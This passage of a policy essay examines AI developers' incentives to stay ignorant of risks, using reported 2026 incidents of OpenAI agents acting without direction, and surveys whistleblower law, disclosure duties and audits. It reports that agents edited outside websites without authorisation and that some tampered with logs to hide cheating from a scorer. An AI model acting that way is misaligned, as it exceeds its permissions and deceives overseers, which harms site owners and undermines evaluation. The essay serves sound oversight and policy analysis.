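OpenAI then began to disclose more. It admitted that its incident reporting needed to improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Later that month the press reported incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would disclose more incidents, but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).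 Koch quotes Altman as saying of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

OpenAI had a legal reason to be slow. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company's legal risks grew because it alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity. But it also had a lot to sort through. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report cited in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Their decision to examine these episodes suggests that they did not prefer to remain ignorant of them.

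Security is another possible reason for delay, because an early announcement can help attackers before a website's owner has fixed the flaw. It is a less convincing reason for not answering members of Congress, because a company can brief them in private. Koch reports that members had asked OpenAI about other incidents without getting answers.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worry about an ignorance alibi. The FTC, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are looking into the Hugging Face incident. Nguyen and colleagues think that if these investigators focus on "rogue" agents instead of managers' decisions and the environment OpenAI built, they risk building the company's defence for it. OpenAI's post does refer to dangerous actions "that no human directed", but it also describes monitoring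 the company didn't run and a warning it didn't pass on. Both would weaken any claim that nobody could have known.

### What outsiders may examine

Outside researchers mostly test frontier models on terms that the developers set. Strauss and colleagues write that, as of 2025, access through a company's programming interface is restricted and often hides details that matter for safety. They add that academic partnerships tend to come with tight limits and require the company's approval to publish. Such rules protect trade secrets and users' privacy, and also let a company decide which questions outsiders can answer.

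Evaluators whom a company invites in get much more access, though still within limits. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment and stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The findings were unflattering. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and some had tried to tamper with logs to keep the scorer from detecting their cheating.

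However, the investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The scope also excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation, according to METR's summary, which the Argentine defence university UNDEF reproduces in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. Three people can't examine everything in six days, so a narrow scope was reasonable. But it left out May and June, the months that matter most for judging what OpenAI should have foreseen. For those months, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

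The people who found the German wiki edits did not need anyone's permission, because the edits and server logs were public. Research that relies on public records can only detect agents that have already reached the open internet.

On 12 September Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of that month, days after its president had signed a White House accord on safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

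OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave few specifics.

The researchers deny that they went beyond their jobs. Korbak had been a contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and says he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable to humans. He says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and reported it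 within minutes.

For Korbak and Balesni, at least, the dispute seems to be about what they could tell outsiders, and seeing the material would largely settle it. If it included security details or plans for unreleased models, the dismissals look like ordinary protection of secrets. If it was mainly about risks, the researchers' account becomes much more plausible. OpenAI had invited METR in, so the dismissals don't show that it wanted no outside scrutiny, though it may have wanted tighter control over what METR learned. Either fear of liability or commercial secrecy could explain that, and neither side has pointed to lawsuits. Whatever the motive, employees who deal with evaluators now have a reason to say less, an effect the three researchers wrote that they feared.

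### What developers may honestly not know

Some ignorance about AI agents can be explained without strategy. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team, who were building agents for customers or staff. The developers ranked risks to their own products and mapped the causes and consequences of one they had tried to reduce. Nine said the technology was too new for their organisations to have established guidance, expertise or clear responsibilities, and one spoke of having to "learn on your own". Eight said hype made it hard to tell what agents could really do, and so which risks were worth addressing.

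The developers did know about many risks, but ordinary obstacles kept them from addressing those risks. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that safeguards required, and nine mentioned time pressure. Fifteen described taking limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to be someone else's job. Contrary to Wagner's theory, 11 developers gave a risk higher priority when ignoring it could bring legal or financial penalties.

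IBM is not a frontier AI developer, and the study covered only people who had already worked on risks. Engineers may not know why a lawyer or executive turned down proposed research. So the interviews can't rule out strategic ignorance higher up in the company, but they show how much ignorance an organisation can produce without it.

OpenAI showed some of both kinds of ignorance that summer. The flaws its agents exploited in the internal server were unknown until the agents found them, so the company could fairly say it hadn't known about them. But one of its teams had seen the agents' behaviour in May, so the company could not claim ignorance of that.

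## Whether whistleblower protections and disclosure duties would help

In May 2026, people at OpenAI saw agents using a message board, which gave them something to report. If nobody had looked, no employee could have reported it, however well the law protected them. Whistleblower protections and disclosure duties may therefore do little about questions that a company avoids, and disclosure duties can give it another reason to avoid them.

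### Who can report what

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main whistleblower section protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

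Covered employees can take such a report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act on it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

Other employees have narrower protection. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an older California law lets them report violations of law, which now include violations of SB 53. Any employee may therefore tell the authorities that a large developer has misled the public about catastrophic risk or broken its own safety framework. The institute also lists gaps in SB 53. The law excludes contractors, who often do safety testing, and outside evaluators. It doesn't protect disclosure to the public, and its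 term "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000.

The other main regimes differ mostly in whom they cover and what counts as reportable.

| | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 and older law | Employees | Violations of law; catastrophic risks, for covered employees only | In force |
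| New York, general labour law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and job applicants, with some protection for relatives | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Violations of law, security flaws, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Bill introduced in May 2025 |

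New York's row shows its general law because the RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, has no whistleblower section. The EU directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it works through member states' own laws, so it may not help an engineer employed in San Francisco. The federal bill would let whistleblowers go to Congress and offer them reinstatement and double back pay. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September 2026. Any bill it has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January.

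All these laws work best when a company has a finding and hides it. A whistleblower can also reveal a decision not to investigate, as Sattizahn did when he described studies that he says Meta's lawyers turned down. Such a report is hard to protect under SB 53, because the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a specific and substantial danger exists, and the test the company skipped might have been the best evidence of one. The employee has a stronger claim to protection if the developer's published framework promised the test, because breaking the framework violates SB 53.

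### What developers must disclose

SB 53 puts its heavier disclosure duties on developers with annual revenue above $500m. Each must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and then follow it. With every new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments under the framework, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1m.

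This creates a duty to investigate only indirectly, because the developer writes the framework, and a company that promises fewer tests has fewer results to report. One useful check is that if a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It would therefore have to explain publicly why it dropped a test, but not why it never adopted one.

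The rules on incidents have a similar weakness, because a company that monitors its agents badly has less to report. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and the RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will give it 72 hours after determining that one occurred. California's definition is also narrow. An incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The log tampering by agents at OpenAI might meet that last condition, but the German wiki edits probably would not.

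The EU comes closer to requiring companies to look for risks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to examine four specific risks (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), to search for others, and in most cases to bring in outside evaluators. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared, but it must still comply with the Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15m if that is higher.

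Signatories send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees much less. This makes a bad result less embarrassing, so companies have less reason to avoid finding one, but it leaves victims and outside researchers dependent on the regulator. Whether risks beyond the four named ones are found also depends heavily on how hard the company searches.

### Whether federal law will replace the state rules

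SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and several proposals would preempt it. The White House's policy framework would preempt state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but it was still a proposal in July 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a House discussion draft from June that would have required disclosure and third-party audits and banned retaliation against whistleblowers.

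The FRONTIER Act, the bill that followed in July, would have the government license independent organisations to verify the largest developers' safety work, with penalties of up to $1m per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would preempt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. If it also displaced California's whistleblower section, the country would gain inspectors who can ask about tests that developers never ran, but employees who know of hidden results would lose some protection. That would be a poor trade, because inspectors without inside sources may not know what to ask for.

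LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In the November midterms, Democrats won control of both chambers starting in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), written after the election, expected the patchwork of state rules to continue, though a federal standard had become possible.

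### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for better evidence of AI's dangers before regulating, as politicians often propose, can prevent that evidence from appearing. The paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label is process. The paper argues that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

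Their 15 proposals include internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection and government institutes that study AI risks. The institutes matter most for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, because whistleblowers and auditors can't supply the missing methods.

Most of the other proposals depend on documentation. Casper and colleagues write that without a duty to document, companies have a "perverse incentive" to keep dangers out of their records. They quote a legal guide warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. If every developer has to keep such records, and courts can compare one developer's with another's, sparse records start to look like negligence. This would reverse Wagner's penalty for knowledge, because failing to do a study would now hurt the company.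 But as of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed, which included the EU, China and the United States, gave courts the power to make that comparison.

They answer the objection that these duties are burdensome by pointing out that the leading developers have already promised to do much of the work. Ensuring that the work is done well is harder, because a company can fill in every required form and still choose tests that it expects to pass. Ramakrishnan's remedy addresses this more directly. He wants government institutions or "credibly neutral third-party experts" to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

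### Voluntary and mandatory audits

The White House accord of September 2026 leaves most of that judgment with the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, use outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, and that President Trump called them "morally binding".

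Koch and the other whistleblower advocates argue that when audits are voluntary, a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". METR's unflattering report on OpenAI suggests that this is too sweeping. But even if a voluntary auditor is honest about the questions it gets to ask, a company that wants to stay ignorant only needs to influence which questions those are.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for legislation, proposing compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and a way to pace frontier development generally. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have the same kind of access as employees. They might hear about a study that a manager turned down, but an auditor reading finished reports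 would not. Anthropic (2026) had proposed in June that developers be required to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to an agency with authority to act. This would create an explicit duty to investigate, at least for the listed risks.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Amodei has said that the laws he supports spare smaller companies by applying only above $500m in revenue, but startups dispute that such exemptions free them from the burden, Lawfare reports. Karpf (2026) also objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, although he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change this. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public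 when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Karpf doubts that its chief executive should decide how the industry slows down.

The objection is stronger against speed limits, which could preserve a leader's advantage, than against audits of the leaders. It also has some force against audits if the companies write the list of required tests, because they would know from what McGoey calls negative knowledge which questions to leave out. This is a good reason to let the regulator or the evaluators add to the list.

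### Making it safer to look

Another approach is to reduce the risk a company takes when it investigates itself. Beginning with Oregon in 1993, several US states made companies' environmental self-audits privileged, so opponents generally can't use them in court. Supporters say the privilege removes the fear that stops companies from looking for problems. Critics say it lets companies hide results from the people they have harmed.

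Both are right about some cases, and the invented firm from the discussion of liability helps show which. If its product had already done harm, a study would raise victims' recovery from 30% to 80% of their damages. If the firm would never have run the study without a privilege, victims lose nothing, because they would have recovered 30% anyway. If it would have run the study regardless, the privilege cuts their recovery from 80% to 30%. A privilege may also encourage secrecy inside the company, because sharing a document widely can forfeit the protection. Sattizahn says that lawyers at Meta reviewed research more closely after the 2021 leaks, and a privilege would give company lawyers another reason to do so.

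The US Environmental Protection Agency lowered penalties for companies that find, disclose and fix their own violations. This encourages companies to look for violations without letting them keep the results secret. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself. If AI developers were offered the same terms, they might also report their small problems and leave the large ones unexamined.

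Independent researchers need a different kind of protection. Someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of service, and risks losing their account or being sued. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people doing research in good faith. Casper and colleagues suggest a milder rule that would require developers to document whether they have such a policy. A safe harbour makes it harder for a company to stop outsiders from investigating, and it doesn't hide anything from victims. But it doesn't give researchers access to internal logs or unreleased models, and companies have to tell genuine researchers from people who only claim to be.

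### A danger that nobody has tested

Suppose a biologist at a large developer suspects that its next model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. She proposes a study, and a manager puts it off until after the release. With the same costs as in the earlier example, the company saves $3m on average by not testing.

A privilege for self-audits would remove the cost of creating evidence, but it would not change the manager's decision, because this company skips the test when it expects to pay for too little of the harm. A $1m fine under SB 53 would also be too small to change the decision, even if the attorney general were certain to win. By the fourth day, penalties at the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1m a day would exceed what the company saved by skipping the test, provided that skipping it counted as a violation.

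SB 53's disclosure rules would do little unless the company's framework had promised the study she proposed. The company's report on the new model would list the assessments it made, and a reader would have to notice that one was missing. The EU's rules would do more, because the code names biological weapons as a risk and the Act requires evaluation whether or not a company signs the code. If she instead suspected that the model deepens lonely users' delusions, the code would leave more to the company's judgment. An outside auditor under the White House accord might never learn of her proposal. An evaluator embedded in the company might learn of it, but would still need the power to insist on the test.

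The biologist could go to the attorney general herself. SB 53's protection would depend on whether her suspicion counts as reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law, so her report might not lead anyone to run the test. But it would create a dated record outside the company of what she suspected before the release. If someone later used the model to make a pathogen, the company would find it much harder to say that nobody could have known.
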